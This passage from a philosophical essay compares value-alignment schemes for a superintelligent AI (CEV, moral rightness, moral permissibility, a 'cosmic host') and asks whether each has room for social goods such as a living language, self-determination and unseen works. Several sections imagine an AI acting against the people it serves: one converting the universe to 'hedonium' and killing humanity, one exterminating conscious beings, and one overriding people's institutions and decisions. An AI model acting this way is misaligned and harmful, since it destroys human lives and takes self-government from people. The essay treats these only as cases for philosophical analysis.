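| Plan | Hedonistic consequentialism | A few prohibitions |
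|---|---|---|
| Turn the whole universe into pleasure, killing everyone | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Do the same but spare one galaxy for humanity | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Let humanity use everything and treat all minds decently | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Let humanity use everything and enslave digital minds | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Suppose also that extrapolated humanity is as selfish as in Arbital's example, and likes each plan better than the one above it. CEV alone would then choose slavery. If morality consists of only a few prohibitions, MP would choose the third plan, the one people like best among those that wrong no one. But if hedonistic consequentialism is true, only the first plan is permissible, so MP and MR would both choose it, even though people like it least. Under the few prohibitions, MR has two permissible plans, and if it lets CEV break the tie, it becomes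 MP.

Under Bostrom's wording of MP, the AI undergoes a controlled shutdown if part of the instruction has no well-specified meaning, if moral realism is false, or if the creators acted impermissibly in building the AI. He means permissibility in an objective sense. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that her patient is allergic to it acts permissibly in the ordinary sense, but not in this one. Under hedonistic consequentialism, the creators acted impermissibly if they could have produced even slightly more pleasure by building a better machine, or the same machine a week earlier. Read strictly, the shutdown clause might then make the AI shut down before it transformed the universe.

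Designers who can't decide between CEV, MR and MP could leave that choice to the AI as well. Bostrom considers giving it the goal of doing whatever we would have had most reason to ask it to do. But some philosophers hold that a person always has most reason to do what is morally best. If they are right, this goal amounts to MR and carries the same risk to everyone's lives.

### One galaxy in a hundred billion

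The first two plans in the table come from Bostrom's example. Suppose hedonistic consequentialism is true and the AI knows it. If it followed MR or MP, it might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organized to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die. We would also lose the much longer and richer lives a friendly superintelligence could have given us.

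Bostrom then imagines leaving the Milky Way to humans and other animals, who could build civilizations there that last for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, so the universe would contain nearly as much of it as if the Milky Way were used too. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this. He admits that someone who prefers it doesn't always put acting permissibly first, but he thinks they may still give morality great weight.

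If hedonistic consequentialism is true, keeping a galaxy as a preserve is wrong, so neither an MR AI nor an MP AI would do it. The example is therefore an argument against both of Bostrom's models. A CEV that included people's wish to act well along with their wish to live might choose the preserve, because CEV doesn't require moral wishes to always override other wishes.

Häggström objects to the claim about great weight. The two plans differ only in what happens in the Milky Way, so he thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. Sparing the Milky Way might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there when 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived there instead. By this measure, the decision would be worse than every other immoral act on Earth combined. Pointing to the pleasure elsewhere is like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares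 Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do himself. He argues only that someone who takes morality very seriously couldn't choose the preserve.

Whether Bostrom or Häggström is right depends on how moral loss is measured. Let w be the weight a person gives to morality, between 0 and 1, and suppose she measures moral success as the fraction of all possible pleasure that the AI produces. Keeping one galaxy in a hundred billion as a preserve for humanity is then a moral loss of w × 10⁻¹¹ to her. If humanity's survival is worth 1 − w to her, she will keep the galaxy unless w is greater than about 0.99999999999. By this measure Bostrom is right, since even someone who cares almost exclusively about morality would choose the preserve. If she instead counts the lost lives themselves, as Häggström does, the number of other galaxies no longer matters and the loss is enormous.

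Hedonistic consequentialism favors Häggström, because on that theory a pleasure is worth the same however much pleasure exists elsewhere. Measuring by fractions also has the odd result that saving humanity would become a much more serious wrong if astronomers found that the other galaxies did not exist, although nothing in the Milky Way had changed. Still, we often judge how much someone cares about a cause by the share of her wealth she gives to it, so Bostrom's remark is reasonable as a description of a person's character. But it doesn't make her choice permissible under the theory he has assumed.

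Diego Caleiro, replying below Grace's post, was "mildly shocked" by Häggström's objection. He compares humans to babies holding a detonator who have somehow managed to build a good AI and bring about more good than anyone had thought possible. Refusing them one small galaxy to celebrate in seems inhuman to him. He also argues that the AI might still be uncertain about ethics after long thought, and that the universe might be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of good would not change the total. He adds that people may be more likely to build the AI correctly if they can expect some of the galaxy for themselves.

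The argument from infinity proves too much. In reply to another commenter, Caleiro accepted that it makes every finite action pointless if morality adds up value across an infinite universe. But then there is also no reason to create hedonium in the other galaxies, and the same argument would excuse Häggström's murderer. Moral uncertainty is a better reason to keep the Milky Way, since doing so sacrifices little and hedges against a mistake about pleasure. However, Bostrom's example rules out moral uncertainty by supposing that the AI knows the truth.

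Caleiro's point about incentives holds even for a strict hedonist. Sparing one galaxy gives up a hundred-billionth of the pleasure, so promising to spare it is worthwhile if the promise improves the odds of success by more than one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom similarly says that it may be morally better to promote a less ambitious proposal that people will accept. But Häggström imagines a programmer making the last change to the code, when she no longer needs anyone's cooperation. She would then need a moral reason to keep the promise even though breaking it would produce more pleasure, and hedonistic consequentialism might not give her one.

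The compromise also depends on human life being, under the true theory, a less efficient source of pleasure rather than a harm. Häggström imagines that every conscious being experiences more suffering than pleasure, and that we have evolved to overestimate our happiness. The best possible universe would then have no conscious beings, and an AI that followed hedonistic consequentialism would try to exterminate them all. A preserve would add more suffering than pleasure, so the theory would not support it even as a nearly perfect second best.

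### Whether CEV already contains the moral truth

Yudkowsky's reply to anyone who wants the AI to follow morality itself rather than people's wishes is that human brains produce all their beliefs about morality, and CEV extrapolates what goes on in human brains, including moral argument. If some chain of moral reasoning is so evident that every human who hears it with an open mind must accept it, he expects the first procedure to produce it on the next round. He doesn't think this will happen, because he considers it unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everybody to find. Grace similarly argues that if people care about objective morality, CEV will lead the AI to investigate it, so she sees little reason to commit to morality first.

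In Bostrom's example, even a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both endorse CEV, because each expects reflection to vindicate their own view.

Yudkowsky's answer covers moral truths that would persuade everybody, but people might be persuaded of a moral truth without caring enough to act on it. The slave-owners in Arbital's example might agree, after hearing every argument, that slavery is wrong, and still want slaves. CEV would then carry out their wish despite their correct moral belief, whereas an MR AI would free the slaves.

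People might also never accept the moral truth. Suppose that it is wrong to favor one's own children over strangers, but human nature makes this impossible to believe, however much people learn or think about it. Yudkowsky's claim applies only to reasoning that open-minded humans must follow, so it doesn't cover this case, and the AI would keep helping parents favor their children. He could reply that someone who rejects a sound moral argument isn't open-minded. That would make his claim true by definition, but the extrapolated people would still reject the argument.

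Arbital's moral theory rules such cases out because it ties the meaning of "right" to each speaker's own extrapolation. A claim that a person would reject after ideal reflection can't be a truth about what she calls right. But this is one of the disputed theories that MR leaves to the AI to assess, so we can't use it to conclude in advance that MR is unnecessary. The theory would also be awkward for MR, because an AI told by its programmers to do what is right might follow the programmers' extrapolated wishes instead of humanity's.

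Bostrom notes that some religious believers think even perfect reason, applied to every scripture, is not enough to reach essential spiritual insights, so they might not regard CEV as the best guide. MR may not satisfy them either, because the AI would also have to find these insights by reasoning. MR has an advantage over CEV only where the AI can discover something that human psychology keeps people from accepting or acting on.

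People would also find an AI hardest to trust when it acted on a moral argument no human could ever accept. If it took children from loving parents because of such an argument, it would look just like an AI that had malfunctioned. That is a good practical reason to prefer CEV, but it doesn't show that CEV contains every moral truth.

### Norms of a cosmic host

Bostrom's later draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), changes what an AI aimed at morality would look for. He treats a society's moral norms as the patterns of praise and blame that its members would show if they were slightly idealized, for example by having plain errors of fact corrected. Moral realism may be true, on some definitions, if there are definite facts about these patterns. He keeps the extrapolation short because a person accused of wrongdoing can correct her neighbors' mistakes but can't make them reflect for a million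 years.

On this account, different communities can have different norms. An MR AI that accepted it might conclude that no moral truths hold for everyone, and fall back on CEV. Powerful people also have more influence over norms, so the weak could be left out. Bostrom answers that norms protecting the weak can arise anyway, perhaps because altruists support them or because one elite faction needs popular help against another. He also counts institutions, cultural tendencies, networks and AI systems, along with individual people, among the things that shape morality.

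Pleasure is less dominant here than in the galaxy example. Bostrom compares the conscious self to a village elder who can overrule the villagers for a while but loses their support if he keeps ignoring their complaints. The complaints reach him through pleasure and suffering. Because human selves work this way, human norms usually give weight to suffering, but they can also give weight to other things.

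Communities can also belong to larger communities, each with its own norms. Bostrom places a "cosmic host" at the top, made up of the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever runs the simulation if we live in one. He suggests that one aim for our AI could be to comply with their norms while also looking after the humans who made it.

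*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), also a draft, gives three possible moral grounds for respecting such norms. The norms might be part of what morality is. We might owe the host deference, as a guest follows the rules of a house even if they seem odd. Or the host might know more about ethics than we do. This last ground resembles the case for MR, except that the AI would defer to others' opinions as well as relying on its own reasoning. There are also prudential reasons, since the host may be able to affect us.

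The question of whose wishes count also arises on a larger scale, where votes might go to persons, civilizations or even units of energy. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. In the most extreme case, an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. But he expects that cosmic norms may let each civilization use part of its resources for its own purposes, which could secure something like the Milky Way preserve. Humans would be fairly easy to satisfy, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, although the expected number is the same.

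All this depends on a host that nobody has observed. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or a simulation. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. The post lists assumptions that need better support, including that advanced aliens are rational and want to expand, and that these aliens and our own AIs would come to think alike. If they did not come to think alike, the host might have no common norms for an AI to follow, and the AI's designers would need another fallback.

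## Which structures have room for goods of the whole

A good of the whole can influence an AI's decision in three ways. Someone may already want it for its own sake, as a speaker may want her language to outlive her. People may come to want it only by living together, as an outsider might after ten years in the village. Or it may count whether or not anyone ever wants it.

Any scheme based on people's wishes or goals can count a good that somebody already wants. People can pick up a wish from each other only if they meet, whether the meeting is modelled, as in joint extrapolation, or real, as in coherent blended volition (CBV). Only Bostrom's two models can count a good that nobody wants, because they allow moral truth to settle matters that wishes don't.

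Living in the village may cause someone to love its language, but she loves the language itself, not the experience of living there. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993), the philosopher John Broome criticizes welfare economists who confuse what causes a preference with what the preference is for. An AI that made the same mistake might give everyone a pleasant simulated childhood in the village and let the real language die out.

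A scheme can have room for a good and still give it the wrong weight. If an AI only adds up people's wishes, a language with four million devoted speakers gets a thousand times as much support as one with four thousand. That is reasonable if a language matters only because it benefits its speakers, but it gives the smaller language too little support if each language also has some value of its own.

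### Taylor's argument for irreducibly social goods

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued for such value in a 1990 essay, *Irreducibly Social Goods*, which opposes the view that "all goods are in the last analysis the goods of individuals". He accepts that this view fits dams and armies, since a dam is good for a valley only because it is good for the people who live there.

Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, complains that Taylor leaves his main terms poorly defined, so any list of his premises is partly a reconstruction. The argument about culture goes roughly like this:

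- Some acts and experiences are possible only against a shared background of meaning.
- A community keeps this background going, and no individual can have it alone.
- Some of these acts and experiences are valuable.
- The culture is not a replaceable means to them, because they could not exist without it.
- So the culture is valuable in itself, and its value belongs to the community.

Vuille illustrates the shared background with a man who waves his hand. He can make this movement on a desert island, but it counts as a greeting only where other people treat it as one. In Taylor's own example, nobody among the Neolithic farmers of upper Syria could have called a woman sophisticated, because their language had no such category.

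Taylor borrows a distinction from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure to explain how individuals depend on the background. *Langue* is the language as a shared system, and *parole* is what particular people say in it. *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving* quotes Saussure's remark that neither the individual nor the social side of language is conceivable without the other. The villagers need their language to joke in it, and it survives only as long as they use it.

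The premise about replaceable means separates a language from a dam. If the dam failed, people in the valley could build a wall or move their houses uphill and be just as safe, but they can't get a language's jokes without the language. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*, adds that people can't know what physics or music will give them until they have spent years on it, and by then those years have changed who they are. Taylor concludes that if such experiences are worth cultivating, the cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

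This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They show that certain benefits to individuals cannot exist without the culture, but all of the culture's value might still come from those benefits. Nobody can play chess without its rules, but if nobody had ever gained anything from the game, it is hard to see why the rules would be worth preserving.

Broome and the political theorist Robert Goodin both wrote comments for the volume in which Taylor's essay first appeared. In *Weighing Goods*, published a year later, Broome defends the "principle of personal good", which says that two outcomes are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. Taylor would need to reject this principle. To refute it, he needs a pair of worlds in which everyone is equally well off and one world is still better. For example, the village language might survive in one world, while in the other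 the villagers' grandchildren speak the national language and live equally good lives. Someone who still prefers the first world believes in a good of the whole. But Taylor's premises about jokes and greetings give no reason to prefer it, because they concern benefits that people get from the language, and people benefit equally in both worlds.

A defender of the principle could also deny that the grandchildren are equally well off, because the loss of the language could harm them even if they never notice it. Broome similarly treats unfair inequality as a harm to the people who get less than their fair share, even though it might seem to be a feature of the whole society. This reply saves the principle, but the principle becomes very hard to test if its defenders can always find an unnoticed harm when an example looks awkward.

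Vuille proposes a simpler test. Suppose four friends hire a car for a holiday. If "the car is good for the group" means no more than "the car is good for each of the four", the good is reducible. Vuille concludes that none of Taylor's examples is irreducible by this test, including friendship and other goods that people value together. He therefore suggests a weaker definition, which covers things that can be good for one person only if they are also good for somebody else. A guest can't enjoy a party where everyone else is miserable, and a race is dull if the other runners don't care about winning. He admits that the idea loses its political and moral importance under this definition.

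A language fits even the weaker definition imperfectly, because a villager who dislikes the language but speaks it every day at the market helps keep it alive for those who love it. Still, Taylor and Vuille both point out that some goods can't be delivered to one person at a time, which an AI could easily miss. As *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving* notes, a household could in theory raise its own army and defend only itself, but nobody can have a friendship alone.

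### Whether someone extrapolated alone could value a language

Separate extrapolation can include the value of a language even if people can value it only because of a shared life. An AI that extrapolates a villager alone starts with a woman the village has already brought up. She knows the jokes, and she may want her grandchildren to know them. Giving her more facts and better arguments does not remove any of this.

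If the AI models a person thinking alone for fifty years, she may forget words, lose touch with the people she spoke to, and stop caring. Designers who want to extrapolate people separately could avoid this by adding knowledge without adding years alone, but they would have to accept less growth.

An outsider starts with no attachment to the language. She can learn from the AI how many people speak it and what they say about it, and she may decide that communities should be able to keep their languages, but that would be a wish about languages in general. To find out whether she would come to love this one, the AI would have to model her speaking it with somebody. It could give her modelled companions who respond to her while keeping the real villagers' extrapolated wishes fixed. This would still differ from growing up together, because she could not change what the villagers want.

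The goods in Vuille's weaker definition raise another difficulty, because people want them conditionally. Suppose two villagers would each enjoy reviving a harvest festival, but only if the other enjoyed it too. If the AI asks each alone whether she wants the festival, both may say no. The AI has to record the whole wish, "I want it if she does", and then look for wishes that can be satisfied together. The same remedy worked when the villagers ranked whole outcomes for their language instead of guessing what their neighbors would do.

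Separate extrapolation can protect a language that people already love, and it can reveal some agreements that nobody has made yet. It is much less likely to reveal a love of the language that would have developed as people influenced each other. Joint extrapolation can reveal that love, but it risks spreading non-speakers' indifference to the speakers instead.

### The work that nobody will see

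The cathedral on the dead planet raises a different problem, because nobody needs to live with or near it. A person extrapolated alone can want it to exist, but the AI will build it only if the scheme counts wishes about the whole world.

Suppose that thirty people in a hundred want the work to exist, and that this is worth 4 to each of them. Building it would cost each of the hundred 0.5. Under a simple sum, the AI should build it:

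30 × 4 − 100 × 0.5 = 70

If the AI counts only what happens within people's own lives, the existence of the work is worth nothing. The thirty might still take pride in it, worth 1 to each. Building it then scores

30 × 1 − 100 × 0.5 = −20

so the AI should not build it. A false report that the work was finished would score 30, because it would produce the same pride at almost no cost. A rule against deceiving people could block the false report, but it would not get the work built.

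When the question is what benefits someone, philosophers have a good reason to count only wishes about that person's own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train, hoping he would recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, the wish comes true, but the life of the person who had it goes no better. The restriction is plausible as part of an account of well-being, but an AI that works out what people want for the world doesn't need to ignore every wish that doesn't benefit the person who has it. The restriction is also hard to apply. If an architect spent forty years planning a project, its success is arguably part of how well her own life went, but it doesn't benefit an admirer who had no part in the planning.

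The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a political reason for leaving out some wishes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguishes personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. He thinks counting external preferences can corrupt a system that is supposed to count everyone equally.

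In one of Dworkin's examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Forty people want to swim, forty-five want to see plays, and fifteen will do neither but want the town to have a pool because they admire athletes. Personal preferences favor the theater by 45 to 40. If the external preferences of the fifteen also count, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin objects that the swimmers benefit twice, from their own preferences and from those of people who wish them well. His more serious cases involve prejudice. If enough people want members of a despised race to have less, and the system counts these wishes, what someone gets depends on how much others respect them.

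The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody in the pool example counts twice. The admirers have one preference each, and ignoring it because it concerns other people would undercount them. Hart seems right about the counting. This is especially clear in a parliament like Bostrom's, where delegates who use their influence to support somebody else's pool have less left for their own interests.

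Hart's reply doesn't solve the problem of prejudice, because a racist's wish can do great harm even if it counts only once. Designers can exclude hostile wishes without excluding every wish about the world, as Cederborg's rule does. Goodin argued in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that even a theory based on people's preferences can have reasons to screen some of them out, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. Neither approach gives the AI a reason to ignore a wish for the cathedral to exist. That wish isn't hostile to anybody, and it isn't even external in Dworkin's sense, because it doesn't assign anyone a larger or smaller share. Fulfilling it does use up resources, but so does fulfilling many other wishes.

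Dworkin's worry applies more strongly to the language. If millions of outsiders find it charming, they might outvote the speakers' children, who would rather use the national language. A rule that excludes hostile wishes might still count their wishes, because the outsiders mean well. It seems reasonable to count the outsiders' wish to pay for a school but not their wish to make the children attend it.

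Dworkin had another reason for protecting a culture. In a 1985 essay on public support for the arts, he treats a shared language, which he describes as inherently social, as the center of a community's culture. He argues that people who inherit a rich culture owe it to later generations to leave it at least as rich. This argument from justice does not depend on how many people want the culture to survive, so an AI following moral rightness (MR) could act on it even if the vote went against protecting the culture.

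All the schemes based on wishes fail to give the unseen work any weight if nobody wants it. Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether the work exists, and every extrapolated person is indifferent between them. Joint extrapolation may have taken account of centuries of conversation, but the combination rule still receives only the preferences of people who are indifferent. Whether that rule is a sum, a bargain or a test of agreement, it will treat the outcomes as equal. If the work takes any resources to build, the AI won't build it.

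Arbital accepts this consequence in the similar case of animals, which have no vote in CEV. If people would not decide after reflection to protect animals, Arbital concludes that protecting them was not right. By the same reasoning, the unseen work cannot be valuable if nobody would ever recognize its value. But this depends on Arbital's theory of what "right" means, and someone who believes there can be value that nobody would recognize will reject the theory for this reason.

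### Whether a predicted decision is one's own

Self-determination is difficult for an AI to provide because part of the value is in people doing things themselves. Goertzel objects that CEV tries to bypass "the process of individual and collective human mental growth" and gives people a world based on the expected result. In his wedding example, part of being Fred is discovering for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out first and arranges his world accordingly, it takes that discovery from him, even if the AI is right. Goertzel also suspects that a mind with all its contradictions resolved might no longer seem human.

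Atkins makes a similar complaint about the whole species and asks why humanity should not keep improving itself until it can solve its own problems.

Yudkowsky partly answers her with a technicality. The programmers and donors behind the AI are human, and they intended it to fix things, so he would call this humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". This is a weak reply, because a country hasn't written its own constitution if a king writes one and imposes it, even though the king is a citizen.

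In his better replies, he limits what the AI does. He expects people to want it to give civilization emergency first aid, but "not do humanity's work on our behalf". The AI should leave people's options open. It should also not argue with them or show its reasoning, because he thinks people should invent their own philosophies. If they could look up what their wiser selves had concluded, they might stop working things out themselves.

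Yudkowsky also expects the AI to give way eventually to direct voting. A person's present decision already counts for something in her volition, but the AI may overrule it if her future self would predictably be horrified. As people learn and mature, their decisions and their volitions should differ less, until the AI has little to correct and people's votes can determine the outcome. He likes that this transition needs no special rule.

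A temporary CEV depends heavily on the AI's judgment of when people have grown up. If the AI wrongly predicts that they would regret a new form of government and stops them from adopting it, they can't prove it wrong by living happily under that government. People might also mature slowly if an AI always stops them before they make a serious mistake. Goertzel's objection therefore applies even to a temporary CEV, although it is weaker if the AI intervenes only to prevent disasters.

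An accurate prediction is not always a substitute for a decision. Suppose an election official knows a voter so well that he can fill in her ballot exactly as she would have. She has not voted, even though he has recorded the right preference. The result still depended on her, since he would have marked a different name if her views had been different. A voter who cares only about getting the government she would have chosen has lost nothing.

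But people often want more from a decision than its result. When they make it themselves, they take responsibility for it, learn from it, and commit to carrying it out. In a passage Rothfork quotes, Taylor describes taking part in one's own rule as "an essential component of human dignity". Even an accurate prediction of what people would decide can't give them that part in the decision. Yudkowsky concedes that before direct voting begins, it will be hard to trace moral responsibility for particular choices within CEV, since perhaps no human intended them.

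More detailed modelling does not clearly help. If the AI uses a rough statistical model, nobody has argued about the institutions it recommends. If the model is so detailed that the modelled people are conscious, they have argued about the institutions and reached a decision. But they would have governed themselves, and we would be receiving their conclusions.

Medicine is a more favorable comparison, because doctors may have to act on what an unconscious patient would want when she can't tell them. Few people would say this violates her independence, though it would if the doctors kept deciding for her after she woke up or used the operation to choose her career. Yudkowsky's first aid is defensible in the same way, as long as the emergency is real and people can recognize when it is over. Doing nothing would not guarantee self-determination either, since a civilization that destroys itself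 can no longer decide anything.

A CEV-based AI should also hold back if extrapolated humanity wants to decide for itself and develop its own institutions. But extrapolated people might prefer to receive finished institutions and spend their time on something else. CEV would then give them those institutions, and if self-determination is valuable even to people who don't care about it, that value would be lost.

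### Three goods under six schemes

The results for coherent aggregated volition (CAV) and CBV depend on what people want now or come to want in real discussions. The results for MR and moral permissibility (MP) depend on which moral theory is true.

| Scheme | The village language | Self-determination | The unseen work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint extrapolation | Has room if speakers keep their attachment or win others over, but discussion may weaken it | Has some room, because people may want the AI to hold back | Has room only if enough people come to want it |
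| Separate extrapolation, then combination | Has room if speakers already value it and can bargain for it | Has some room, as a wish, but no common debate takes place even in a model | Has room if wishes may concern the whole world, but not if they must concern one's own life |
| CAV | Has room mainly through a general principle about languages, because long lists of goals score badly | Has some room, because the AI's goals change along with people, though the AI calculates them | Has little room, because few people now have such a goal |
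| CBV | Has room if speakers take part and can accept some mixture | Has the most room for participants, and much less for everyone else | Has room if a participant proposes it and others accept it |
| MR | Has room if morality gives it value, even if no speaker wants it | Has room as a moral value, but the AI judges how much it matters | Has room if things can be good without anyone experiencing them |
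| MP | Has room if letting it die is wrong, and otherwise depends on CEV | Has room if interference is wrong, and otherwise depends on CEV | Has room if not building it is wrong, and otherwise depends on CEV |

CAV does better on self-determination than on the other two goods because it starts from people as they are and lets them grow on their own. It does badly on the unseen work because an AI that starts from people's present goals won't look for something they might want only after long reflection.

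MR is almost the reverse. An MR AI could build the cathedral for a civilization that had never thought of it, but it could also replace that civilization's institutions with better ones even if everybody objected. Even if it were right about which institutions are best, people might not regard the resulting laws as their own. Sadian (2009), in a thesis on Taylor's political thought, reads Taylor as holding that appeals to universally binding values are unlikely to promote solidarity in pluralistic societies. An AI that understood this might count the lack of solidarity as morally bad, and interfere less.

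MR also puts goods of the whole at the most risk if the moral theory is unfavorable to them. If pleasure is the only good, an archive and a translator are better than a living language whenever they use fewer resources and please people equally. Self-determination matters only for its effects on pleasure, and the unseen work wastes stone. MP does no better, because hedonistic consequentialism permits hardly any choices. By contrast, a theory with only a few prohibitions would probably not forbid leaving a planet empty, so under MP the cathedral would depend entirely on people's wishes.

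### Existing goods and new ones

CEV as Yudkowsky first described it favors goods of the whole that already exist, because it requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the AI needs 20% support to prevent a particular loss and 70% to create a particular new thing, with support adjusted for strength and opposition. If 30% of humanity wants an old cathedral to stand, the AI will stop people from demolishing it, but it won't build an equally fine one on the dead planet if only the same 30% wants it. If somebody else built the new one, that 30% would be enough to protect it.

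The bias also affects wishes that people acquire only through a long shared life. Such wishes will often be a medium or long distance from what anyone wants today, and Yudkowsky gives distant wishes more power to stop things than to start them, so they would mainly protect things that already exist. If outsiders would come to love the village language after two hundred years of growing up together, that could be a good reason to prevent a law banning it now. It would be a much weaker reason to found new communities where new languages could develop.

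This caution is reasonable because a language that dies without leaving records is gone, while a cathedral that isn't built this century can often be built in the next. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something slightly more valuable. On his view, the bias in favor of the old cathedral would be more than a precaution, because it would partly reflect what is valuable.

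The same rule can also protect bad features of a whole society, such as a caste system, which a determined minority may value as its inheritance. If 30% of people still support the system after extrapolation, the AI might treat abolition as a narrow loss and prevent it. Opponents of caste would need to show that their objection counts as opposition to keeping the system, which depends on what the AI treats as the starting point.

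Because Yudkowsky no longer wanted this rule to apply to the first round, a strong enough win could remove the protection before it had saved anything. If people kept the rule, the village language would be safer, but new communities would need far more support to get started.

The rule helps self-determination in each single case, but many small acts of prevention can add up. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, and a different 20% of humanity wants to rule out each of ninety of them. If the AI considers these requests one at a time, it will grant them all and leave only ten futures. Steering humanity into those ten in a single step would have required much wider agreement. To avoid this, the AI would have to keep count of the futures it has already ruled out and require more agreement for each further one.
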